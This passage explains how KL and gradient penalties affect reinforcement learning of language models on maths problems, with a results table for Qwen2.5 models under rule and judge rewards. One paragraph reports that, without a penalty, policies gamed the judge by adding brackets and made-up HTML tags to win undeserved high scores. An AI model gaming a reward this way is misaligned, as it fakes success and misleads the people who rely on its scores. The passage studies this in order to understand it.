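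With a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty with a β of 0.001 outweighs that reward only if the answer's log-ratio exceeds 1,000 nats. A penalty this weak barely affects the optimum's accuracy, but it still favours the filtered model over other policies that are always correct. Dymetman notes that without the penalty, the objective gives every such policy the same score, including one that repeats a single memorised solution. The result then depends on the path of training and on the starting model, which keeps some influence because training can reinforce only the answers that the policy samples.

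The case for dropping the penalty depends heavily on the type of reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the correct answer and returned a score. Both types of reward also included small rewards for correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

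| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than before training. In the runs with the smaller model, the policy had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding brackets and made-up HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β, which was 0.05 in these runs, so a weaker penalty might have hurt the smaller model less under the rule. The gradient penalty did best in every column, which suggests that training on a learned reward requires some constraint on the policy,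 but not necessarily one that keeps it close to a reference.

When a rule checks every answer correctly, no penalty is needed to keep the policy where the reward can be trusted. But many rules check only part of what matters, as in the digit task that Moya and colleagues designed. Training can also go badly with a sound rule. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics without any penalty, accuracy on the most difficult questions rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest questions held steady. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the most difficult questions reached 16.2 percent.

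The penalty can also stabilise training when the reward is checkable, as it did in the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues. But it only delayed the late decline that Huang and colleagues studied, so it does not prevent every kind of instability.

Another concern is that a model will forget skills that the reward does not measure. The evidence on this is weaker on both sides. For InstructGPT, OpenAI combined the KL penalty with extra training on ordinary text to keep scores on standard language tests from falling. ARMOR has no KL penalty, and when Huang and colleagues used it to continue DAPO training, scores on general science and knowledge questions rose by 2 to 6 points. When they combined it with another training algorithm that often did not use the reference's answers, those scores fell by 1 to 2 points.
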